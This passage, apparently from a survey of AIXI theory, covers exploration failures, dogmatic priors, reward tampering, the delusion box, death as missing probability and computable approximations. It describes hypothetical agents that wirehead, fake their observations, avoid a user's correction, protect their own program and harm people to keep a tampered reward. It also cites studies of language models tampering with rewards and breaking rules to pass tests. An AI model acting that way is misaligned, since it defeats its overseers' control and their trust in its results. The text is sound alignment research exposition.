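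Hutter's self-optimising theorem still gives a guarantee for some classes of environments. If some policy approaches the best possible value in every environment of a class, then so does an agent that plans with a Bayesian mixture over that class. Averaged over the mixture, the Bayesian agent does at least as well as the other policy, so its average shortfall must shrink as the other policy's shortfall shrinks in every environment. Its shortfall in the true environment must then shrink too, because that environment's weight doesn't fall to zero.

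*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* says this theorem has confused many readers because Hutter's original statement didn't make clear which policy produces the history. For the Bayesian agent to succeed on the history it produces itself, the other policy must do well when it takes over from the Bayesian agent partway through. It isn't enough for the other policy to do well on its own history, as a policy that explores thoroughly from the start usually does.

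Hutter proved that the condition holds for ergodic environments with finitely many states, provided that the agent plans further ahead over time. Exploring such an environment from scratch takes a roughly fixed number of steps. If it takes 100, exploration uses a tenth of the horizon of an agent that plans 1,000 steps ahead, but only a thousandth if the agent plans 100,000 steps ahead. The proof also requires the agent's mixture to contain only ergodic environments. AIXI's mixture includes environments with traps, so the guarantee doesn't apply to AIXI even when its actual environment is ergodic.

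### The good enough effect

Laurent Orseau proved in the early 2010s that AIXI can also fail in environments without traps, because it stops exploring even when exploring would do no lasting harm.

The version of his proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses a world with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5. The other starts a detour that gives no reward and returns the agent to where it started. The detour lasts until only $1/t$ of the agent's discounted future remains, where $t$ is the step at which the detour starts. With a discount factor of 0.95, a detour that starts at step 100 takes 90 steps.

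Suppose the agent kept taking the detour forever. Each time it set out, the true value of its policy would be at most $1/t$, which shrinks to zero. Its own estimate would also shrink to zero, because it learns the value of what it does. But the agent always gives at least some fixed weight $w$ to the world it is really in, where playing safe is worth 0.5, so it can always expect at least $0.5w$ from playing safe. Since it maximises expected reward, it won't keep choosing something it expects to be worth less than that, so it eventually stops taking the detour for good.

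A second world could be identical up to that step but give a reward of 1 for the other action every time afterwards. The agent has the same history in both worlds, so it makes the same choices and receives 0.5 per step forever when it could have received 1. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". The commuter would show the same effect if she gave up on the bus in February and the company doubled its fleet in March.

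His result holds for every prior that gives weight to all computable environments, so choosing a better universal machine can't avoid it. Genewein and colleagues describe the same behaviour more favourably, saying that AIXI explores when it expects the information to be useful and stops once it is certain enough. The agent is right to stop by the standard of its own prior, because the worlds where more exploration would help have too little weight to justify it. It fails only by the standard of asymptotic optimality, which requires success in those worlds too.

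### The indifference prior and the dogmatic prior

Orseau's result leaves open how badly AIXI can do. Leike and Hutter answered this by constructing universal priors that meet every formal requirement but make the agent behave absurdly.

Their *indifference prior* applies to an agent that lives for a known number of steps, $m$, and has two actions, 0 and 1. They design a universal machine on which every program starts with a key of $m$ bits. If the first bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's first action for the other one before the rest of the program reads it, and if the bit is 0, the machine leaves the action unchanged. The second bit does the same to the second action, and so on. All keys are equally long and so have equal weight. Whatever the agent does, the world is therefore equally likely to receive a 0 or a 1, and every policy has the same expected reward. The construction is artificial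 because every program on this machine is longer than $m$ bits, and it fails if the agent lives for more than $m$ steps.

The *dogmatic prior* doesn't need a fixed lifespan. It can tie AIXI to any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish. Leike and Hutter start from an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and invent a world $\nu$ with two rules:

- As long as all the agent's actions have agreed with $\pi$, percepts come with exactly the probabilities that $\xi$ gives them.
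- From the first action that departs from $\pi$, the reward is 0 forever.

Because a program can compute $\pi$ and approximate $\xi$ from below, it can also approximate $\nu$ from below. The invented world is therefore a proper member of AIXI's class of environments. The new prior mixes it with the old one:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This is still a universal prior, because every environment with a positive weight in $\xi$ still has one, though multiplied by $\varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the invented world has a weight of 0.5 and $\xi$ has a weight of 0.005, so the agent places $0.5/0.505$, or about 99%, of its belief in the invented world.

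If the agent follows $\pi$, both parts of the mixture assign the same probability to whatever it perceives next. Bayes' rule then multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio stays at 100 to 1, and even after a million steps the agent is as sure of the punishment as it was at the start.

At each step it can obey or deviate. If it obeys, the next percept has the same probability under both parts, and continuing with $\pi$ is worth $V^\pi_\xi$. If it deviates, it gets nothing in the invented world and at most 1 otherwise, so deviating is worth at most

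$$\frac{1}{1.01}\times 0 + \frac{0.01}{1.01}\times 1 \approx 0.0099.$$

Obeying $\pi$ is therefore the only optimal action as long as the agent expects more than 0.01 from it. For example, the agent will keep obeying a policy that collects only a fiftieth of the available reward.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for $\pi$ earns 1/3 per bit, less than the 1/2 it would average by tossing a coin. An agent choosing among slot machines can get stuck in the same way on any machine that pays something.

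The agent makes no mistake in its reasoning. If disobedience really did mean zero reward forever, following $\pi$ would be sensible, and the agent has never seen evidence to the contrary. The fault lies in the prior, but the agent can't discover this without disobeying, which it believes would risk zero reward forever.

### Why no invariance theorem protects AIXI

Changing the universal machine adds only a constant to the limit on errors for Solomonoff's predictor, but AIXI has no similar guarantee, even when the change is small. Any program for the ordinary machine will run on the dogmatic one with about $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ extra bits, which is about seven for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Seven extra bits raise the limit on the predictor's total wrong guesses by seven when the sequence is deterministic, but they can cause AIXI to lose most of the available reward at every step.

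The same construction undermines Legg–Hutter scores, which are expected rewards under the same kind of prior. If a policy $\pi$ scores close to the minimum on the ordinary machine, so does AIXI with the dogmatic prior for $\pi$. One can also keep AIXI unchanged and change the machine used for scoring, much as Hibbard described. If that machine gives 99% of the weight to a world in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to 1 forever, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while some other policies score at least 0.99. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

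A high score doesn't require the ability to learn, either. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can do well by memorising what AIXI would do in its early steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the steps after step 100 carry only about 0.6% of the total weight in the score. An enormous but finite lookup table of AIXI's first 100 actions, with an entry for every possible history, would therefore come within 0.006 of AIXI's score.

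Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the choice of machine, but every policy satisfies it. Suppose a policy $\tilde\pi$ were at least as good as $\pi$ in every computable environment and better in one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. Some environment reproduces the percepts of that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the action $\pi$ takes next, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ does better than $\tilde\pi$, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if $\pi$ isn't, because its program needs to contain only that history and that action. The same argument applies to any policy $\pi$. Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal was correct, but the property doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that ignores its percepts.

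Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of universal machine. But their results concern the worst choices of machine, and don't show that a typical machine, or one a sensible designer would pick, leads to a dogmatic agent.

### Adding exploration

Since the trouble comes from too little exploration, one remedy is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward justifies.

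Knowledge-seeking agents ignore rewards and choose actions for the information they expect to gain. One version looks for percepts that it can't predict, so it is distracted by noise, such as coin tosses. A better version looks for percepts that change its beliefs about which environment it is in. Unlike AIXI, it learns to predict the results of all actions, including those it doesn't take, but it doesn't use what it learns to collect rewards.

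Tor Lattimore's BayesExp combines this agent with AIXI. Whenever the information it could gain exceeds a threshold, it explores for a whole effective horizon. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent never permanently stops exploring. Lattimore proved that BayesExp is *weakly* asymptotically optimal, meaning that its shortfall from the best possible value, averaged over all steps so far, goes to zero. This holds on any universal machine, provided that the agent's horizon grows more slowly than the number of steps it has taken. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic policy can satisfy the stronger condition that the shortfall itself goes to zero.

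In Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for much simpler problems, the agent instead draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current beliefs. It follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, then draws again. Under the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about one draw in a hundred picks an ordinary environment, so the agent has about a 63% chance of picking at least one in its first hundred draws. If the best policy for that ordinary environment differs from $\pi$, the agent will deviate and discover that no punishment follows.

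*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal *in mean*, meaning that its expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment of the class. The intuition is easiest to follow for deterministic environments. Some sampled environments have a best policy that also works well in the true environment, so acting on them does no harm. Others predict more reward than the true environment can provide, and the agent loses confidence in them when it receives less. A third group predicts too little reward. The agent may learn nothing by acting on one of these, but when it acts on a sample from the first group, it will receive more reward than the third group predicted, which is evidence against that group.

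Another option is an optimistic agent, which plans as if the most favourable environment it still considers possible were the true one. The possibility of punishment therefore doesn't deter it until it has ruled out every better hypothesis. Peter Sunehag and Hutter showed that such agents can also be asymptotically optimal.

All this exploration can lose a lot of reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with a row of slot machines. The first pays almost the maximum, $1-\varepsilon$, exactly one of the $n$ others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With $n = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 100 plays, a Bayesian agent stays with the first machine and ends up 1 point short of the best possible total. Thompson sampling tries the others one after another and ends up about 50 points short on average. If the prior is sound, the extra exploration is mostly wasted, so it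 is worthwhile only as protection against a bad prior.

Traps are a more serious problem. An asymptotically optimal agent has to try everything, including actions it thinks are very likely to be disastrous, because one of them might lead to something better. Once it is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad, so any of them achieves the best value still available and the agent counts as optimal. The criterion also doesn't count performance over any finite period, so an agent that wastes its first billion steps can still satisfy it. The guarantee is therefore of very little use to a designer who cares about what happens to the agent within a human lifetime.

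Asymptotic optimality is more useful if the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls an environment recoverable if an agent that acts badly for a long time and then switches to the best policy can expect almost as much reward from then on as if it had followed that policy all along. In such environments, and with a suitable discounting scheme, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean also has sublinear regret. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so its average loss per step goes to zero under these conditions. This result is much stronger because it counts the rewards the agent lost while learning, but it doesn't cover the pair of environments where the first action determines all later rewards.

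### Choosing a better prior

The other remedy is to keep AIXI as it is and rule out bad machines. Leike and Hutter regard the machines behind their two priors as unnatural, but they had no definition of a natural one. Markus Müller had tried to define one in 2010 using a random walk among universal machines, in which the walk is more likely to move from one machine to another if the first can simulate the second with a short program. The natural machines would be those the walk visited most often in the long run, but the walk never settles into stable frequencies.

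One could instead pick a reference machine and accept only machines that can simulate it, and that it can simulate, with short programs. But this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine, and it may not exclude enough machines. The dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The ordinary machine can simulate the dogmatic one with a program whose length depends mainly on the length of a program for $\pi$, which is short if $\pi$ is something like "do nothing". A limit on program length would therefore probably exclude complicated dogmas more easily than simple ones.

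Genewein and colleagues suggest the more practical approach of collecting as much data as possible from sources of interest and training an approximate universal predictor on it. The agent's starting beliefs would then come largely from the actual world. This might make a baseless fear of punishment less likely, but they haven't proved that it would.

They also claim less for AIXI than Hutter did in 2005. They write that AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior. The negative results don't contradict this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which extends AIXI to agents that predict themselves, likewise proves that its agents approach the best responses given their own beliefs. Such a guarantee is only as good as the agent's beliefs, since an agent with the dogmatic prior also has the highest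 expected reward under its own prior.

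## Reward, tampering and death in AIXI-type agents

A better prior would improve AIXI's beliefs, but AIXI would still maximise a number arriving on its input channel. Its designers presumably care about something else. They might want a clean house and use the number to tell the agent how clean it is. If the agent finds a way to set the number itself, it no longer has a reason to clean.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this reward tampering. An agent can tamper with the program that calculates its reward, or with the information that program receives. A self-driving car would tamper with the information if it found a GPS bug that made it appear to have arrived, and then stopped driving. Rats came close to tampering with the program in a 1954 experiment, in which pressing a button sent a current into the pleasure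 centre of their brains. They pressed it so eagerly that they forgot to eat and sleep. Researchers often call this kind of tampering wireheading.

In ordinary gaming, by contrast, the agent exploits a badly chosen reward without interfering with it. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and learns to drive in circles. The designer can fix this by choosing a better reward. But as *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) points out, the remedy for wireheading is to keep the agent from controlling its reward signal at all.

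### Why the agent would take over its reward

An agent that has never tampered with its reward doesn't know whether tampering would work. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smiling human. The reward might depend on the smile or only on the picture in the camera. Both hypotheses have predicted every reward so far, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. The agent can find out which is right by gluing a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera.

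As with action R in the earlier example, the test can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks it will probably fail, provided that the agent has enough steps left, can remove the photograph afterwards and won't be punished.

If the photograph doesn't work, the agent can discard that hypothesis. However, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the sending of the reward itself satisfied the humans. This is because the agent learns about its goal only through the rewards it receives.

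An agent that succeeds would then have an incentive to protect its arrangement. It might get rid of anyone who could remove the photograph, and it could always use more energy to make its sensors slightly safer. In the University of Oxford's account, this conclusion applies to agents far more capable than today's and depends on several assumptions. AIXI might never try the photograph, since it can stop exploring when its current reward is good enough.

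### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau examined whether agents with other goals would do the same. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. Each of the agent's actions consists of an ordinary action in the world and a program for the box, which can rewrite observations before they reach the agent. At first, the box passes everything on unchanged. The agent isn't told that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider the box's existence likely. They also assume that the outside world can't read the program, so nobody can respond to it directly.

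A reward-maximising agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

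$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If $\bar r$ is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. The agent needs to rewrite only the reward, so it can still see everything else that happens.

A goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose reaching the goal takes ten steps, but three faked observations would make it look achieved. Reaching the goal is then worth $2^{-10}$ and using the box is worth $P \times 2^{-3}$, so the agent uses the box if $P$ exceeds 1/128.

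A prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly. The real world is complicated, so the agent makes errors when predicting it. The agent therefore replaces its view of the world with a box that shows only zeros, which it can predict without error.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent, introduced in the previous section as a remedy for too little exploration, has a goal that the box can't satisfy. It wants observations that rule out hypotheses about its environment, and seeing a sequence it programmed the box to show teaches it nothing about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best suited for general AI.

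They argue for these claims informally rather than proving them, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows the true environment. They expect the learning version to behave similarly. Even if it does, an agent that cares only about information is of little use to a designer who wants a clean house, and its goal doesn't prevent it from harming people to learn something.

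Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's program. Under certain conditions, the best reward-maximising agent then acts as if its only goal were to keep that program intact, because only losing the program could still lower its reward.

### Designs that remove the incentive

Everitt and colleagues look for designs in which a reward-seeking agent gains nothing by tampering. Their running example is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles. A standard agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects everything.

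An alternative agent scores possible futures with its present reward function, even if that function will later change, so it gains nothing directly by rewriting the function. But it may foresee that a correction would make it stop collecting rocks, and so avoid the user and go on collecting them. If the agent instead plans as though its present reward function will guide all its later actions, it has no reason to seek or resist correction, so the user corrects it on its way and it collects diamonds.

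This works only if the reward function depends only on the state of the world and affects the world only through the agent's actions. The agent must also be able to apply a reward function to imagined futures. AIXI receives rewards only as numbers and has no access to the function that produced them.

The agent could also fake its observations, for example by taping pictures of diamonds to its camera. Hibbard proposes basing reward on what the agent believes about the world, since an agent that remembers taping up the pictures won't believe that the diamonds are real. This requires an accurate model of the world, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent without one will fail in much simpler ways, such as by mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. A harder problem is that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. AIXI's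 beliefs are weights on programs, and a program can predict percepts perfectly even if no part of it obviously represents a diamond.

### Missing probability as death

AIXI's prior is a semimeasure, so the probabilities of the next percept can sum to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its probability of death. Death here means that the agent receives no further percepts, and therefore takes no further actions, since a policy chooses an action only after a percept.

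They prove that for an agent maximising expected reward, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. The agent's designer doesn't have to specify this zero, because a future without percepts adds nothing to the sum of rewards.

Suppose that an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can stay where it is, for a reward of 0.2 at every step, or jump off a cliff and die. The values are

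$$\text{stay: } \frac{0.2}{1-0.9} = 2, \qquad \text{jump: } 0,$$

so it stays. Now subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards lie between −1 and 0 instead of between 0 and 1:

$$\text{stay: } \frac{-0.8}{1-0.9} = -8, \qquad \text{jump: } 0.$$

The agent now jumps. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, because it lowers the value of every policy equally. Here it doesn't lower the value of death, because a dead agent receives no rewards. If the designer instead modelled death as an explicit state and lowered its reward to −1 as well, jumping would be worth −10 and the agent would stay.

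These calculations assume that the agent knows its environment. AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it can never learn from its own death. Suppose it gives equal weight to two environments, one with a 10% risk of death at every step and one that is identical but safe. Each step it survives multiplies the relative weight of the dangerous one by 0.9. After 50 steps that weight is about 0.005, so the agent is more than 99% sure that it is safe, even if the risk is still 10%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it takes goes to zero, whatever the true risk. The result doesn't cover actions off that path, so AIXI may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it.

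"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" suggests using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that wants to die would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. The paper concedes that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem. The proposal also relies on the agent treating real shutdown as the end of its percepts. AIXI's missing probability comes from programs that stop producing output, which need not correspond to the computer being switched off.

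### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance instead. On this reading, some hypotheses have stopped making predictions, and the agent does not know how to distribute their share of the probability among the possible percepts.

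They reached this question by giving AIXI goals other than reward. A general utility function assigns a number to a whole history, and percepts need not contain rewards. The discounted sum of rewards and the knowledge-seeking agent's goal are both examples. Wyeth and Hutter require the function to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future have very little effect on its value. Otherwise there may be no best policy, because the agent can always do better by waiting longer, like Hutter's agent that kept putting off its holiday.

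A general utility function doesn't by itself prevent tampering. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, yet it uses the delusion box because its utility depends only on observations. A history also includes actions, so a utility function could penalise tampering, but someone would have to specify which actions count as tampering.

If some probability is missing, the agent also needs a rule for calculating expected utility. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which considers each level of utility in turn, finds the probability that the agent can guarantee for reaching at least that level, and adds up the results. For the bus commuter, let a punctual bus be worth 10 and a late one 2, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and the remaining 0.2 missing. She is certain to get at least 2. The further 8 has a guaranteed probability of only 0.5. The Choquet integral is therefore

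$$2 \times 1 + 8 \times 0.5 = 6.$$

This is the same as assigning all the missing probability to the late bus. If she treated the missing probability as the probability of death, the expected utility would be 5.6, and if she rescaled the probabilities to add up to one, it would be 7. For bounded utility functions, the Choquet integral always equals the lowest expected utility that any assignment of the missing probability can give.

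In the cliff example with negative rewards, the worst possible future after jumping is a reward of −1 forever, which is worth −10. Staying is worth −8, so an agent that uses the Choquet integral doesn't jump. When rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst future is zero reward forever. The two readings then give the same value, so standard AIXI fits both.

They can also lead to opposite choices, as in an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous". Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each time there is an even chance that no percept comes and the interaction ends. Successive rewards count for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. On the death reading, always choosing action 2 is worth

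$$2\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18 + \dots\right) = \tfrac23,$$

so the agent avoids the risk. On the ignorance reading, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every remaining step, because this environment has no smaller reward. The agent is then sure of at least 1 in total, and the extra reward from action 2 adds 1/3, so the risky policy is worth 4/3. If the interaction really does end, this agent has made a serious mistake.

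The Choquet integral has a computational advantage. If the utility function is nonnegative, continuous and lower-semicomputable, and a program can approximate the environment's probabilities from below, then a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. On the death reading, this generally fails when rewards can be negative. The result doesn't make AIXI computable or directly improve the known approximations, which need only a weaker property. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and that a well-founded way of rescaling the probabilities might be better.

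### From AIXI to trained systems

The tampering arguments assume an agent that predicts its future rewards and plans to increase them. AIXI does this by definition, but a trained system might not. During training, an algorithm uses rewards to adjust the system's parameters, which makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A system that has learned to clean and one that has learned to raise its reward can behave identically until they get a chance to tamper. One objection listed for the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* is that trained models may not optimise reward. Everitt and colleagues model agents that, like AIXI, learn while in use. They expect many of their results to carry over to systems that learn beforehand, but leave the details to later work.

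A trained system could also tamper without planning to. If it stumbles on a way to change its reward during training, the extra reward reinforces whatever it did, even if the system has no concept of reward.

Experiments show that language models sometimes pursue a score at the expense of the task. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models tampered with their rewards under conditions that the researchers had constructed. It also cites ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a coding agent can pass them all only by breaking a rule. These results don't show that the models plan over their future rewards as AIXI does, because a habit learned in training could produce the same behaviour. Better evidence would be a model raising its reward in a way unlike anything that had worked in training, especially if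 it first had to give up some reward to do so.

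## AIXI's incomputability and its approximations

No program can calculate AIXI's choices, and this is a more basic difference between AIXI and trained systems than how they use rewards. How closely a program can approximate AIXI depends on which part of AIXI it has to calculate and how much error its designer accepts.

### What a program can approximate

A quantity is computable if a program can calculate it to any requested accuracy and then stop. Programs can still approximate many quantities that aren't computable. For example, one can guess whether a program will ever halt by running it and answering "no" until it halts and "yes" from then on. The answer changes at most once and is eventually right, but while it is "no", nobody can tell whether it is final. A quantity is limit-computable if a program's successive guesses settle on the right value, even if there is no signal when they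 have done so.

The universal mixture's probability for a given log can be approximated from below, by an estimate that only ever rises. Predicting the next entry is harder, because it requires dividing one rising estimate by another. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that these predictions are limit-computable but that no program can approximate them all from below. The paper also considers removing every program that prints only a finite log, because these programs keep the probabilities from adding up to one. On some universal machines the resulting predictor isn't even limit-computable, because running a program for a finite time can't show that it will keep printing forever.

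*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) identifies two more difficulties that arise when choosing actions. One is that two actions can be tied in value. Suppose taking the bus and walking are both worth exactly 0.65 to the agent. A program's estimates might put the bus slightly ahead after an hour, walking slightly ahead after a day, and so on forever. If the program always picks the option that is ahead, its choice may never settle. It doesn't matter which option the agent takes, but no finite calculation can establish that the two values are equal, since a difference might still appear at the next decimal place.

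If the program accepts a small loss and switches only when another option is ahead by more than, say, 0.01, it eventually stops switching because the estimates converge. With small enough margins, the resulting policy is ε-optimal, meaning its value is always within a chosen distance ε of the best possible value.

The other difficulty comes from Hutter's original definition of value for an endless future, which counts only the rewards in histories that never end. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and then no more percepts, while action β gives 0.01 and then rewards of 0 forever. Under this definition α has a value of 0, so the agent picks β. To apply the definition, a program would have to determine which hypotheses keep producing percepts forever, and it can't do that by running them. Leike and Hutter instead count every reward that arrives, even if the history later ends. If rewards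 are never negative, looking further ahead then never lowers the total, which makes ε-optimal AIXI limit-computable.

| What a program has to find | How close it can get |
|---|---|
| The universal mixture's probability for a log | Estimates that rise towards the right value |
| The mixture's prediction for the next entry | Limit-computable |
| ε-optimal actions in a known, computable environment | Computable |
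| Exactly optimal actions in a known, computable environment | Limit-computable |
| ε-optimal AIXI, counting every reward | Limit-computable |
| ε-optimal AIXI, endless future, counting only histories that never end | Not limit-computable on some universal machines |
| Exact AIXI | Not computable on any universal machine |

Under the original definition, which counts rewards only in futures that never end, exact AIXI isn't limit-computable for some choices of universal Turing machine. If the definition instead counts every reward, Leike and Hutter's results leave open whether exact AIXI is limit-computable.

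They argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit-computable, since otherwise no ordinary program could approach it and it would be useless as a guide to practice. This requirement is weak, because a program that meets it may still be giving the wrong answer after a century.

### Why no program computes AIXI

If a program could compute AIXI's policy, another program could use it as a subroutine to run a hostile environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows the policy and a reward of 1 forever after the agent first deviates. This environment would be computable, so AIXI's prior would give it some positive weight, say 1/1000.

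In this environment, the agent follows its policy, receives zeros and learns to expect them. Eventually it expects less than 1/1000 if it keeps following the policy. But it expects at least 1/1000 if it departs, because every percept has matched the hostile environment's predictions and that environment has lost no weight. An agent that maximises expected reward would depart, so the policy isn't AIXI's.

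For any computable deterministic policy, a programmer can build an environment in which the policy earns nothing forever, although one different action would have brought full reward from then on. Every computable approximation of AIXI with a deterministic policy therefore fails in some environment of this kind. By the same argument, AIXI itself would eventually take the action that brings full reward.

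### AIXItl

Hutter proposed a computable substitute, AIXItl, which competes only with agent programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ computing steps to choose each action.

A more obvious approach would be to keep AIXI's formula and allow only environments whose programs stay within such limits. But the agent would still have to search every possible future. With two actions, two percepts and a horizon of 50 steps, there are $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible futures. Hutter adds that this approach only guarantees that the agent does as well as other brute-force agents, and a brute-force chess player given a reasonable amount of time plays very badly.

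AIXItl therefore searches through agents instead of environments. Each candidate program reads the history and outputs an action together with a rating, which is an estimate of the future reward the program would earn under the universal mixture if it stayed in control. AIXItl takes the action with the highest rating. This would be hopeless if a program could win by printing an enormous number, so Hutter admits only programs for which there is a proof that their ratings are never too high. The whole procedure is as follows:

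1. Go through every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it is a valid proof, in a fixed system of logic, that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard any program longer than $l$ bits.
3. Run every remaining program on the history so far. If a program takes more than $t$ steps, stop it and set its rating to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest rating, receive the next percept and go back to step 3.

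Useful programs of this kind exist because AIXI's value can be approximated from below. A program can run the approximation for a fixed time and output the resulting estimate, which never exceeds the true value. With enough time, the estimate gets arbitrarily close to that value.

Suppose one program suggests the bus with a rating of 6, another suggests walking with a rating of 6.5, and a third suggests the bus with a rating of 1,000 but has no proof. AIXItl discards the third program and walks.

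Choosing each action takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ computing steps. If $l$ is 100 bits, about enough to store a dozen letters of text, and $t$ is a million, that is about $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ steps. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would need 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe, to choose one action. The search for proofs happens only once but takes even longer, on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps. A proof about a program is typically much longer than the program, and for proofs of 1,000 bits there are about $10^{301}$ strings to check.

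Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof, but his theorem measures how good a program is by its provable rating. A program that performs very well but can't justify a high rating counts as poor, and AIXItl may ignore it. Hutter doubts that good decisions are ever made entirely without justification, but grants that turning the justification into a provable rating might take too long.

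AIXItl also needs about $2^l$ times as much computing time per action as the programs it is compared with. Hutter would have preferred an agent that is the best of all those with the same time limit, but he suspects that no such agent exists.

Switching between programs can cause further losses. Suppose program A has a rating of 10 today. Tomorrow it is still worth 9 but can justify a rating of only 2, so AIXItl switches to program B, which has a rating of 3. The original 10 was a safe estimate only if A stayed in control. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through. He expects little trouble if the agent's task divides into separate episodes, such as a series of chess games.

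Like AIXI, AIXItl also depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, because its ratings estimate reward under the universal mixture. With a dogmatic prior, the program with the highest justified rating may well be the one that follows the policy that the prior favors.

### Penalising slow programs

Part of the problem is that AIXI's prior ignores how long a program takes to run. Hutter illustrates this with RSA, an encryption method that is secure because nobody knows a fast way to find the two prime factors of a large number. A program that factors the public key and then decrypts the message is short, so AIXI would need very little experience to learn to read encrypted messages, even though the program might run for longer than the age of the universe.

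Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, halves a program's weight each time its running time doubles. If factoring the key takes $2^{100}$ steps, the decryption program's weight falls by a factor of $2^{100}$, the same reduction that 100 extra bits of length would cause under AIXI's prior. Programs that have already run for a very long time can contribute only a little to a prediction, so one can stop the calculation with a known bound on the remaining error. This makes the predictions computable. But the agent has to assume that its world is quick to compute, and it will be slow to learn any regularity that takes a long calculation to produce. Genewein and colleagues say that agents of this kind are still impractical.

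### MC-AIXI-CTW

In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues restricted the hypotheses much further and built an agent that could run on an ordinary computer. The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, is named after its two components, Monte Carlo tree search and context-tree weighting.

Context-tree weighting is a data compression method that predicts each bit from the bits just before it. Each hypothesis is a tree that specifies how many previous bits to use in each situation. For the bus, one tree might use only the last day if the bus was late that day, and the last three days if it was on time. There are 5 trees that use at most two bits, 26 that use at most three, and 458,330 that use at most five. The method computes an exact average over all the trees, with more weight on simpler ones, yet the work per bit grows only in proportion to the maximum number of previous bits a tree can use. Veness and colleagues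 extended the method to take the agent's actions into account.

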